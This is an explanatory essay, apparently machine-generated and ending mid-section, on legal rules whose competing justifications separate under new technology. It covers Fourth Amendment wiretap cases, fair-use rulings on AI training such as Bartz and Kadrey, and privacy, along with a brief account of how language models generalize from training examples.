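# Rules whose competing justifications only coincided by accident, and what models learn from them

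## How one rule comes to have two justifications, and what separates them

People often accept the same rule for different reasons. One lawyer might defend copyright law's restriction on copying books because the words belong to the author, and another because unlicensed copies cost the author sales. The two lawyers had little to disagree about when the usual offender was a printer who copied a whole book and sold it, because that printer took both the words and the sales. New technology can produce cases that would be allowed under one reason and forbidden under the other, as happened in the 2025 copyright rulings on training AI systems. Somebody then has to decide which reason the rule is meant to serve.

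Within a few years, artificial intelligence has separated the justifications for several rules in copyright, privacy, employment and accident law. It also creates a problem that the printing press and the telephone did not, because people now ask language models about the new cases, and those models learn from text written while the justifications still led to the same answers. The telephone caused a similar split in the law of police searches a century ago. Judges and scholars have argued about that split thoroughly, which makes it a good example for defining the terms.

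### The terms

A *rule* here is a norm as people word it or apply it, without its reasons, such as "no search of a house without a warrant" or "no dogs in the restaurant." A *justification* is a reason someone offers for having the rule. It must be specific enough that a person who has never read the rule could use it to decide a given case. "Privacy is important" is too vague, but "officials should not listen to conversations that the speakers meant to keep between themselves" is specific enough. A *verdict* is the answer for one case, such as allowed or forbidden, liable or not liable. People can derive verdicts from a rule's wording or from any of its justifications.

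Two justifications *coincide* on a set of cases C when they lead to the same verdict on every case in C. In symbols, J₁(c) = J₂(c) for every c in C, where J₁(c) and J₂(c) are the verdicts that follow from each justification in case c. Outside C, the two may agree or disagree. For a working legal rule, C is roughly the cases that have come up, plus those the rule's makers could picture.

Often a fact about the world explains why the two justifications match. This is the *linking fact*, F, and it holds in every case in C. Let c be a case in C, and let c* be the same case except that F no longer holds, along with whatever follows from that change. For example, if copying becomes cheap in c*, then c* also has more copies. The justifications themselves stay fixed, so that neither can be rewritten to save the match. They coincide *by accident* if J₁(c*) ≠ J₂(c*). A case like c*, in which two justifications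 of one rule give different verdicts, is a *separating case*.

The match between the two justifications is an accident because neither includes a claim about walls, and either could still hold without them. The fact linking them can still be important and long-lasting. Walls have blocked sight and sound for as long as there have been houses.

### The wiretap in Olmstead

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures of "persons, houses, papers, and effects" and limits the warrants that judges may issue. *Code version 2.0*, by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006), describes the system it grew out of. A householder could sue anyone, including a police officer, who entered his property and went through his things, but a warrant obtained beforehand protected an officer from the suit. The British Crown had abused this system by using general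 warrants, which let officers search private homes without suspecting anyone in particular. The framers wrote the amendment to prevent that practice.

Two justifications fit this history. On the property justification, the amendment keeps officials from trespassing on what belongs to people. On the privacy justification, it keeps officials out of private conversations and private papers. In 1791 the difference hardly mattered, since an official who wanted to know what people said or wrote at home generally had to get into the home. For officials acting without a warrant, the verdicts come out like this:

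| Case | Property justification | Privacy justification |
|---|---|---|
| Officers break into a house and read the letters there | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer on a public street watches who comes and goes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agents tap a telephone line from the street | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Officers hide on private land and watch a man outdoors hand over a bottle | Forbidden | Allowed |

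Wiretapping reached the Supreme Court in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Roy Olmstead ran a large liquor-smuggling business in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents listened to its telephones for nearly five months and filled 775 typewritten pages with notes. They placed their taps in the basement of a large office building and in the streets near the suspects' houses, without ever trespassing on the suspects' property. The Court had to decide whether prosecutors could use the notes.

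The government conceded that if wiretapping was a search at all, this wiretapping was an unreasonable search and the evidence was inadmissible. That makes the case close to a controlled experiment, because the outcome then depended only on what counts as a search, and so on which justification the judges used.

Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a majority of five to four, relied on the property justification. "There was no entry of the houses or offices of the defendants," he wrote, and the wires outside were no more part of a man's house than the highways were. He added that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, identified what had linked the two justifications. When the framers wrote, he argued, a government could get at what people kept to themselves only by "force and violence." The telephone had supplied a subtler means, and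 Brandeis expected others, including ways to reproduce papers in court without taking them out of the drawer.

Lessig illustrates the disagreement with invented numbers. Suppose that a ban on trespass protected 90 percent of personal privacy in 1791, but only 50 percent once people had moved much of their talk onto the telephone. Taft kept the ban constant and let the protection fall, while Brandeis wanted to change the ban to keep the protection at 90 percent.

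Brandeis's view became law in *Katz v. United States*, 389 U.S. 347 (1967). FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth from which Charles Katz passed on gambling information. The appeals court had accepted the recordings because nobody had entered the booth. Justice Potter Stewart answered that the amendment "protects people, not places." Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the amendment's words could not mean this and that it was not the Court's role to rewrite them.

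The property justification survived nonetheless. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court held that police carried out a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from Google, because people reasonably expect such records to stay private. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but relied on property instead, writing that the location data "qualifies as his personal property," as quoted by CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The justices still disagree about which justification to use, 98 years after the telephone made the Court choose between them.

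### Lessig's worm, and the limits of translation

Lessig also constructed a case that he considers harder than the wiretap. In it, the FBI releases a worm, a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, to look for one classified document. The worm scans each computer's whole disk. If it finds the document, it reports that fact to the FBI; otherwise, it erases itself. It doesn't slow the computer down, the owner never learns of it, and it can't report anything about the owner's letters or photographs.

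The worm's official search of everyone's files resembles a search under a general warrant in that it requires no suspicion, but it doesn't burden the people searched. In 1791, an officer with a general warrant had to break into a house and ransack it, so searching everybody burdened everybody. The amendment can be read as forbidding all searches without suspicion or only those that are burdensome, and the worm's search is forbidden under only the first reading. These two justifications are a different pair from property and privacy. A rule can have several justifications, and a new technology may make one pair lead to different results while another pair still leads to the same one.

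Lessig calls this *latent ambiguity*, meaning a choice between values that the makers of a legal text never faced because the technology of their day did not present it. *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1996) gives an earlier version of the example, in which the worm hunts for pirated software. Lessig predicted that courts would allow it. He argued that the amendment's test is reasonableness, that the burden on the innocent is slight, and that people already live with a great deal of monitoring.

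*The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (Root, 2026) describes how the warrant in *Chatrie* made Google go through the stored movements of all its users to find the few who had been near the robbery. In this respect, the warrant resembled the worm. The Court called the result a search even though the people searched would have noticed nothing. This is some evidence against the 1996 prediction, but it is not decisive, because a search can still be reasonable and because Google, unlike the worm, handed over data about bystanders.

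Lessig calls his remedy for cases like the wiretap translation. A translator says "danke" in Germany and "merci" in France to keep the meaning the same. A judge should likewise work out what a constitutional text achieved in its original setting, then look for the reading that achieves it in the present one. Taft asked only what the framers would have done and did that, while Brandeis went on to ask what would now have the same effect. The legal scholar Jack Balkin (2020), in *Translating the Constitution*, points out that a judge who translates in this way preserves the framers' purpose, stated fairly abstractly, rather than the text, and may depart from the words to do so. In this report's terms, translation keeps a justification and adjusts the rule.

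Keeping a rule's justification, though, requires knowing which justification to keep. The framers left no record of choosing between "no suspicionless searches" and "no burdensome ones," because nobody in 1791 could have had the first without the second. Lessig raises this objection himself, and describes latent ambiguities as "those instances where fidelity runs out." He borrows another example from the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. The Sixth Amendment gives a defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. In an eighteenth-century courtroom, confrontation was two-way because the defendant and the witness could see each other. Video lets one see the other without being seen, and in *Maryland v. Craig* (1990) the Supreme Court accepted one-way confrontation, at least where strong interests weigh against the two-way kind. Lessig likes the outcome as policy but can find no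 source for it in anything the framers decided.

The wiretap may not be the easier case. Lessig calls it easy because he thinks the framers consciously chose to protect privacy. His evidence is that official intrusion into the home was one of the grievances behind the Revolution. But a home is both property and a private place, so people would resent officers ransacking it whether they valued property or privacy. If a choice can be translated only when someone had to make it, a defender of Taft can reply that the framers never had to choose between property and privacy. A few older cases, discussed below, are better evidence for Brandeis because property and privacy did not coincide in them.

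### Why such rules are common

Lawmakers mostly do not agree on a justification before they agree on a rule. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) explains that people who disagree about first principles can still agree about what to do, often by leaving the principles out. In one of his examples, some supporters of protecting endangered species think that people owe something to nature as such, some want stable ecosystems, and some hope for medicines from little-known species, but all of them can vote for the same law. Sunstein considers this largely an achievement, since it lets judges with limited time and deep differences decide cases together without first resolving their philosophical disagreements.

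This kind of agreement settles the verdicts but not the reasons for them, so it is little help in cases the parties did not foresee. If chemists could one day synthesize every useful compound without studying wild plants, the supporter who wanted medicines would no longer have a reason to protect the plants, while the one who felt a duty to nature would have as much reason as before.

The wording of the rule will not settle the matter either, for reasons the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule covers acts that share some easily recognized feature, because acts with that feature usually lead to the harm the rule is meant to prevent. In Schauer's example, a restaurant owner puts up a sign that says "No dogs allowed" after a dog annoys the customers. The sign is both too broad and too narrow for its purpose, because it excludes a placid guide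 dog that would annoy nobody and does nothing about other sources of annoyance, such as noisy children.

Schauer's gap lies between a rule's wording and its purpose, and it exists even when everyone agrees what the purpose is. A second purpose adds another gap, between the two purposes. Suppose the owner also worries about hair in the food. The placid dog would make no noise, but its hair would still be a problem for the kitchen, and the sign doesn't show which worry led the owner to put it up. As long as every dog that turns up is noisy and sheds, the customers have no pressing reason to ask, because arguing about the justification would take time and goodwill without changing any verdict.

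### Four kinds of linking fact

Cost is probably the most familiar example. Before the printing press, Lessig notes, copying was so expensive that authors hardly needed legal protection. Spies and eavesdroppers were also expensive to use in the eighteenth century, so people had a good deal of privacy at home that no statute had given them. When such a cost falls, it is unclear whether people had a legal right to that privacy or whether the law had simply never needed to address the question. Lessig expected judges to take the second view, because "friction doesn't convert to a right" without some further argument. Costs also tend to fall gradually, so nobody can say exactly when the separating case arrived.

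Other rules relied on only a person being able to do the task. A search used to mean that a person looked, and a person who looks for one document also sees others, remembers some of them and may talk. Objecting to being searched was therefore nearly the same as objecting to having one's secrets known, until a program could scan a disk and report a single fact. Trained dogs, which may sniff for contraband at airports without probable cause, were a small earlier example in law.

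Scale can matter even when the act stays the same. An officer who follows one suspect around a city for an afternoon is doing ordinary police work. If the police could follow everyone all the time, the practice as a whole would be different, even though each act of following would look much the same. The Court emphasized this point in *Chatrie*. Google recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, which let police later reconstruct, with almost no effort, the movements of any number of people whom nobody had suspected at the time.

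The remaining kind of linking fact is that two effects always occurred together. Breaking into a house both disturbed the occupants and exposed their papers. When a witness could see the accused, the accused could also see the witness. Neither effect had to be expensive or rare, because the physical layout of the act was enough to link them.

The kinds overlap, and the worm belongs to all four because it is cheap, needs no human reader, runs on every machine, and searches people without disturbing them. The possible remedies still depend on which kind matters in a given dispute. A legislature worried about scale can cap the number of searches, and one worried about the lack of a human reader can require an official to sign for each search. Neither measure would satisfy a person who objects to any search without suspicion, however rare and well supervised.

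### Telling an accident from a deeper unity

Some pairs of justifications never give different verdicts. The test for this follows from the definition. To test a pair, we can write down both justifications, change only the linking fact, and derive a verdict from each without consulting the other or the wording of the rule. If the verdicts differ, the match was an accident. If they agree under this change and every other change anyone can think of, the two are probably one justification worded two ways, as with "officials should not overhear private talk" and "private talk should stay out of officials' hearing."

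A harder case is one where one justification is a means to the other. Suppose someone values the ban on trespass only because it keeps conversations private. When the wiretap comes up, she will give up the property verdict without regret. The verdicts differ, so their earlier match was an accident, but the difference doesn't reflect a conflict of values. She wants a rule that protects privacy better. Brandeis treated property this way, but Taft and Gorsuch did not. The test therefore needs a follow-up question: would supporters of each justification still want its verdict in a case where that verdict no longer brought the other benefit?

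The test also assumes that the meaning of each justification stays fixed, but it may change. In *Chatrie*, Gorsuch reached the same result as the majority, which relied on privacy, by treating records on Google's servers as the suspect's own property. Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026) objects that little in existing law gives a user a property right in data that Google compiles and stores. If "property" expands to cover whatever people expect to keep private, the two justifications will coincide again, but only because the property justification will no longer be independent of the privacy one.

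Legal historians may object that the justifications never coincided so neatly, and that lawyers had always disputed the reasons. The opinions in *Olmstead* support this objection. Brandeis could cite *Boyd v. United States* (1886), in which the Court condemned an order to produce an invoice although no officer had entered anyone's premises, and *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), which extended the amendment to sealed letters in the mail, far from the sender's house. *Hester v. United States* (1924) belongs in the bottom row of the table above. Officers trespassed on a man's land, hid a hundred yards from his house, saw him hand over a bottle of whisky, and were allowed to testify about it.

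Taft had an answer to each. A compulsory demand for papers could count as a seizure in the ordinary sense of the word. A letter is a "paper," and the government that runs the mail has undertaken to protect it. The trespass in *Hester* involved no search of a person, house, papers or effects. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the privacy justification fits *Boyd* and *Hester* more naturally because it needs no special explanation for either.

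So the objection is right that cases separating the two justifications existed before the wiretap, and on balance they favored Brandeis. It does less to weaken the idea of coincidence, which is always relative to a set of cases. In the great majority of searches, officers entered a house and went through it. The property and privacy justifications led to the same result in those cases, and lawyers could treat the rest as oddities until the telephone made them common. The objection does change how to read an old record, because a few half-forgotten exceptions may be better evidence of a rule's justification than thousands of routine cases.

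### How a language model learns from old verdicts

Language models learn from old records. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a program runs through a very large amount of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. The text typically includes court opinions, statutes, advice columns and many arguments about all of these. After pretraining, a model can continue a passage in Taft's manner or in Brandeis's, depending on how the passage begins.

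*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples of the behavior developers want. People may write the examples, or the model may produce several answers for people or other models to grade. Some developers also write a model specification, which describes how the model should behave, and use it to produce or grade the examples. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution.

*Generalization* is what the trained model does in cases unlike those in its training. Training changes the parameters according to a score that depends only on the examples. If every example lies in C, where J₁(c) = J₂(c), then a model whose verdicts follow J₁ and a model whose verdicts follow J₂ get the same score, so the examples give no reason to prefer either. When a user describes a separating case, the model's answer has to depend on something else, such as tendencies left over from pretraining,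 which pattern the network can represent more easily, or a stray exception like *Hester* in the data. The answer need not follow either justification. It may follow the wording of the rule instead, or change with the phrasing of the question. Real training text contains more than verdicts, however, because judges publish their reasons, including the reasons of the side that lost.

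## Copyright: taking an author's words and taking an author's market

Books are especially useful for pretraining because they are long, consistent and well written. A developer has to copy a book to train on it, and Anthropic and Meta copied books in bulk without the authors' permission. Authors sued both companies, and the judges had to consider what the rule against unlicensed copying is for.

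The suits depend largely on fair use, a defense in American law that allows some copying without permission. The Copyright Act requires judges to consider the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. Courts call a use "transformative" if it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and that finding helps the copier. The Act does not fix the weight of each factor, so judges applying the same test can disagree because they have different ideas of why copyright exists.

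### Three justifications for one rule

Under the *incentive* justification, the law should stop a kind of use if its becoming common would create so many substitutes for authors' works that people would have much less reason to write. Under the *expression* justification, the law should stop people from giving the public a substantial part of an author's wording without permission. Under the *consent* justification, a work belongs to its author, and nobody should use it in a way the author has not agreed to.

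All three justifications support banning the sale of pirated novels. The incentive and expression justifications rarely gave different results in other cases either, because anyone who wanted to use an author's book to undercut that author had to copy its text. A rival could study a successful novel and write a similar one, but that took talent and months of work and produced only one competing book.

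A language model can learn from romance novels and then write a new one that repeats none of their sentences. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2025), a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models, experts for both sides used prompts designed to make the models recite the plaintiffs' books. Neither side got more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any book.

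The table gives the verdicts for cases in which the authors have not given permission.

| Case | Incentive | Expression | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling pirated copies of a novel | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A parody that borrows much of a song and ruins demand for it | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A search index of scanned books that shows short snippets | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
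| Training a model that neither repeats the books nor competes with them | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Training a model whose users flood the market with new novels | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The same flood from a model that learned from no copyrighted books | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

American courts ruled on parodies and search indexes before language models arrived. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court held that market harm counts only when the new work substitutes for the original. A parody may kill demand for a song by ridiculing it, but people do not buy the parody in place of the song. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an appeals court let Google scan whole books and show searchers scattered snippets of them.

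These rulings are hard to reconcile with the consent justification, since the owners had not agreed to either use. The parody ruling also counts against the expression justification, unless its defenders add an exception for comment and criticism. Only the incentive column matches the courts in all of the first three rows. That is some evidence for the incentive justification, of the same kind that *Boyd* and *Hester* supplied for privacy. However, none of these older cases involved a flood of new works.

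### Two rulings in two days

Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* on June 23, 2025. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It trained its Claude models on selections from both collections. Three writers whose books were in those collections sued.

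To train its models, Anthropic made a working copy of each selected book, a cleaned copy, and a copy in which numbers stood for short runs of characters. The writers argued that the finished models also held compressed copies, and Alsup assumed for the purposes of his ruling that the models had memorized the books almost word for word. He still found the training transformative, "spectacularly so." Filtering software kept infringing text from Claude's users, and the writers did not allege that any had got through.

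This reasoning depends on whether, under the expression justification, the wrong is copying an author's words or putting them before readers. The distinction hardly mattered when people copied books so that someone could read them, but training makes copies that no member of the public reads. Alsup considered what reached the public, and the table uses the same test. A judge who objected to the copying itself would forbid training, and the search index as well.

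The writers also argued that Claude would cause an explosion of works competing with their own. Alsup assumed that it would, but held that this did not matter. He wrote that their complaint was no different from one that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works," and that the Copyright Act exists to advance original works, "not to protect authors against competition." The result on this point therefore depended on which losses copyright is supposed to prevent, much as the government's concession in *Olmstead* left only the meaning of "search" to decide.

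Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey*. He also ruled for the AI company, but he rejected Alsup's reasoning. Chhabria wrote that copyright is above all about "preserving the incentive for human beings to create" and that harm to the market matters more than the purpose of the copying. He thought teaching children to write was "not remotely like" building a product one person could use to generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity they would otherwise take.

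Chhabria called the harm *market dilution*. A model's output may infringe nobody's copyright and still take sales from the books the model learned from, or keep readers from finding them in online stores. He expected readers who want Agatha Christie to go on buying her books, but thought AI-generated mysteries might prevent the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to continue writing. He thought news articles, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels were more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

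Earlier courts had paid little attention to this kind of harm because, Chhabria explained, they were usually comparing one original with one later work, and a single work that was similar without being a copy could do only slight damage. This is the linking fact as a judge saw it. Chhabria argued that fair use must account for "significant changes in technology," a phrase from the Supreme Court, and he adjusted the rule to keep protecting the incentive to create, as Brandeis had done for privacy. Alsup's approach was closer to Taft's. He left authors' rights to exclude others unchanged and accepted that their incomes might fall.

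Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren works fairly well for what the learner takes. A pupil who reads good novels picks up technique, structure and style, which nobody owns, and Alsup called it "unthinkable" to charge readers each time they drew on a remembered book. The comparison works less well for the effect on authors. The trade group Copyright Alliance objected to it on grounds of speed and scale in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*. Another difference is that a child who grows up to write novels is one of the people copyright is supposed to encourage, so a flood of books by former pupils would mean the incentive was working.

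Both judges had to deal with *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), probably the most important of the older exceptions here. Accolade, a video game company, had copied Sega's code to find out what its own games needed to run on Sega's console, and an appeals court accepted this although the games would compete with Sega's. Alsup cited the case for his statement about competition. Meta cited the same two pages to Chhabria, who distinguished the case, reasoning that the rival games gained nothing from the creative expression in Sega's code, while a language model writes better because it has learned from authors' choice and order of words. *Sega* fits either view because Accolade wanted only the functional parts of the code. The court had no reason to ask what would follow if someone copied creative writing to produce more of it, so the case contains a latent ambiguity in Lessig's sense.

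Though the facts of their cases differed somewhat, Alsup was stricter than Chhabria about how a company got its copies and less strict about what happened to the market afterward. Alsup held that Anthropic's pirated library was not fair use because each download displaced a sale, "copy for copy," and later training did not excuse it. Anthropic settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, which covered only its past liability for the pirated works, according to Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*. Meta had also downloaded its books from pirate sites, but Chhabria judged those downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training, and thought that losing a few sales to AI developers could not change the result. Unlike Meta, Anthropic had kept its pirated books as a permanent library even when it did not plan to train on them.

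Neither judge accepted the consent justification. The authors in both cases argued that unlicensed training had cost them the fees they could have charged for it. Chhabria called this argument circular, because every unlicensed use costs the copyright owner a fee, so the owner would win every fair use case. Alsup accepted that a market for training licenses could develop but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were all open to licensing their books for training, but Meta had never approached them.

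Alsup and Chhabria both considered how to encourage new works, so their disagreement was not simply between expression and incentive. Alsup cited the incentive to create, and his opinion makes sense as a view about how best to get more original works. Chhabria began from the goal of making literature, music and other arts widely available, and he counted Llama's usefulness for producing new expression slightly in Meta's favor. The incentive justification aims both to keep people writing and to give the public plenty to read, and nobody needed to separate these aims while only people could write books. A model may give the public more to read while discouraging people from writing. Chhabria gave priority to human writers without explaining why the number of new works should not be enough. Surveys of what the public thinks copyright is for could be relevant to which aim comes first.

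### What an author would have to prove

Chhabria thought market dilution would often win cases for authors, but the plaintiffs in this case lost. They had not mentioned market dilution in their complaint, and their evidence for it was a short passage in an expert's report about AI-generated books on Amazon. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books soon afterward. Chhabria ruled on that record but admitted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality." Llama 3 came out in April 2024, so the finding is weak evidence about how the much stronger models of late 2026 affect book sales.

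He said the authors had not shown that Llama could write such books, that the books on Amazon competed with theirs in particular, or how many sales they had lost to that competition. They also had not compared the actual market with one in which developers could not copy their books.

The last of these may be the most difficult. Chhabria held that the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but did not learn from copyrighted books. Suppose a romance writer would sell 10,000 copies a year without language models, 7,000 if models had learned only from books out of copyright, and 6,000 if they had learned from copyrighted books too. She loses 4,000 sales to models, but only 1,000 of those count, because she would have lost the other 3,000 without the copying. Chhabria expected the actual difference to be large in most cases, since both sides' evidence indicated that training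 on books makes models better at long pieces of writing.

That difference could shrink. The evidence in *Bartz* suggests that Anthropic could have trained its models without the plaintiffs' books, or without any books, if it had spent more on computing power and on staff writers to compose good examples. A developer that did so might flood the market with nearly as many competing works without copying anything. The incentive to write would suffer almost as much, but authors would have no copyright claim. Protecting that incentive may therefore require a different rule, such as a tax or a subsidy.

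Licensing has a related weakness because the fees would go to people who have already published something worth licensing. Chhabria expected AI companies to pay for books if they could not take them for free, and he dismissed the idea that having to pay would stop the technology. But the beginner he worried about, the next Agatha Christie, has no earlier books to license and would still face the machine-written competition.

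### Why the Ross ruling settles little

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from opinions. ROSS's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The staff used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial court found that ROSS had copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny it.

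The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote, "This is no more than an ordinary copyright case." ROSS had taken text nearly word for word, used it without permission, and competed for the owner's customers. It had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. ROSS's conduct was wrong under all three justifications, so the judges did not need to choose between them.

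ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, because the product showed them only passages from opinions, which anyone is free to copy. If, as in Alsup's analysis, only the words that reach the public matter, ROSS had an argument that it took no expression in the relevant sense. *Ross* would then also separate the two justifications, and the result would favor the market-based view.

After the trial court ruled for Thomson Reuters, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) asked in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* how ROSS differed from earlier companies whose copying had also stayed out of sight. The closest he came to an explanation was that ROSS's tool did much the same job as Westlaw's headnotes, which lead a researcher from a legal question to the relevant opinions. ROSS's own lawyer conceded on appeal that the two products were "at some level" the same to a user, according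 to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. A general-purpose language model can write a competing novel, but it can also translate a letter or fix a computer program, so its makers can argue that it has a different purpose from the books it was trained on.

The court also stressed that ROSS's system was not generative, meaning that it created no new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers nonetheless expect to test the ruling's reach in the pending AI cases. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning also threatens companies like OpenAI. It may do so on questions such as whether hidden copying can infringe, but the case did not involve large numbers of new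 works that copy nobody's text.

### The argument over dilution in the OpenAI litigation

The next ruling on dilution may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York. He is handling the combined suits that *The New York Times*, other news publishers and a proposed class of book authors brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled by late November 2026. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims about training.

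On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the defendants argue models learn from works without reproducing them, while the publishers argue unlicensed copying yields products that compete with their work. At least 44 of the briefs discuss market dilution, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the theory. By her count, 29 briefs support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and eight support neither. The briefs OpenAI has cited in its favor include the US government's, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

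The plaintiffs' supporters mostly base their arguments on the losses. The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose revenue and visibility to AI-generated books "built on the backs of their own works." Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would make genre novelists more worried about "us substituting for them on Amazon." The prediction is evidence that someone at the company foresaw substitution, but it doesn't show that any has happened. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, responded to claims about healthy competition by arguing that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

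Opponents answer that copyright has never protected authors from this sort of loss. Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition." The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*, and those romances copy nothing from Julia Quinn's novels, copyright gives her no right to keep them off the market. That is correct about the romances, but the plaintiffs are suing over the copying done to train the model. Chhabria's theory counts lost sales as a reason not to excuse that copying, even when the new books don't infringe.

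Authors Alliance also warned that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." A publisher might one day use dilution against a human writer who studied pirated thrillers and then wrote dozens of imitations. Chhabria partly addressed this concern in his opinion, because he thought works written one at a time would rarely do enough damage to matter. Judges would still have to decide how many works are too many, and neither the statute nor the older cases specify a number.

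In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which supports neither side, Sag objects that individual rights are "a poor fit" for collective harms. Each author owns the rights in a few books, while a flood of competing works comes from training on an enormous number of books. Removing any one novel from the training data would not shrink the flood, so it is hard to say that copying that novel harmed its author. Courts can get around this difficulty by asking what would happen if everyone behaved as the defendant did. Alsup did this when Anthropic argued that one lost book sale was too small to count. Sag leaves room for "indirect expressive substitution" as a market harm in some circumstances, although Chhabria had cited an earlier article by Sag among the arguments against counting dilution.

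The expression and incentive justifications are likely to differ most for news. Copyright covers a reporter's wording but not the facts in the story. Most people who read about a fire or an election want the facts, so a model that restates them in new words may satisfy readers without taking anything the expression justification covers. Reporting is expensive, and a newspaper that loses readers this way has less reason to pay for it. Chhabria expected news publishers to have a stronger dilution claim than novelists, largely for this reason.

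Stein could avoid the choice by finding too little evidence of lost sales, as Chhabria did. He could also rule on other grounds. The Copyright Alliance argues in its brief that training is not transformative and that a real market for training licenses now exists. If Stein accepted the licensing argument, the plaintiffs could show market harm without proving that any reader had bought a machine-written book.

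### Works with no human author

The rule that only a human can be an author has similarly split justifications. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the refusal. The court relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act, which ties the length of protection to the author's life and lets the author's family inherit rights, provisions that make little sense for a machine.

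The rule against copyright in machine output has two familiar justifications. One is that copyright rewards effort, and a machine needs no reward. The other is that copyright protects personal expression, and a machine's output is nobody's personal expression. The two gave the same result as long as the person who needed a reason to make a work was also the person who composed it. They can differ with an AI system, because someone may spend a great deal of money building and running it without composing anything. Copyright in the output would give that person a reason to produce more, but the output would still be unprotected under the second justification.

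The incentive side of this argument splits as it did in *Kadrey*. Wanting a larger supply of works is a reason to protect machine-made novels, but wanting people to keep writing is a reason to leave them unprotected, since exclusive rights would make flooding the market more profitable.

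## Privacy: choosing to reveal something and being hard to watch

In copyright, the justifications coincided partly because a person needed months to write a competing book. A similar limit on human labor made two justifications coincide in privacy law. The rule is that what people expose to others is not private, so a neighbor may notice who visits, and a police officer may watch a suspect walk down the street, without asking permission.

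Under the *consent* justification, people who reveal something accept the risk that it will spread, so collecting it does not wrong them. Under the *power* justification, the law can leave exposed facts unprotected as long as nobody can cheaply gather enough of them to learn how a person lives. Someone who visited a clinic, a union meeting and a bar in one week let strangers see her at all three, but each stranger probably saw her at only one. Connecting the visits would have required following her all week, which was rarely worth the expense.

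Both justifications permitted ordinary watching because following people was expensive. If following everyone becomes cheap, the justification based on consent still permits it, since people reveal no more than they did before, but the one based on power no longer does.

### Practical obscurity

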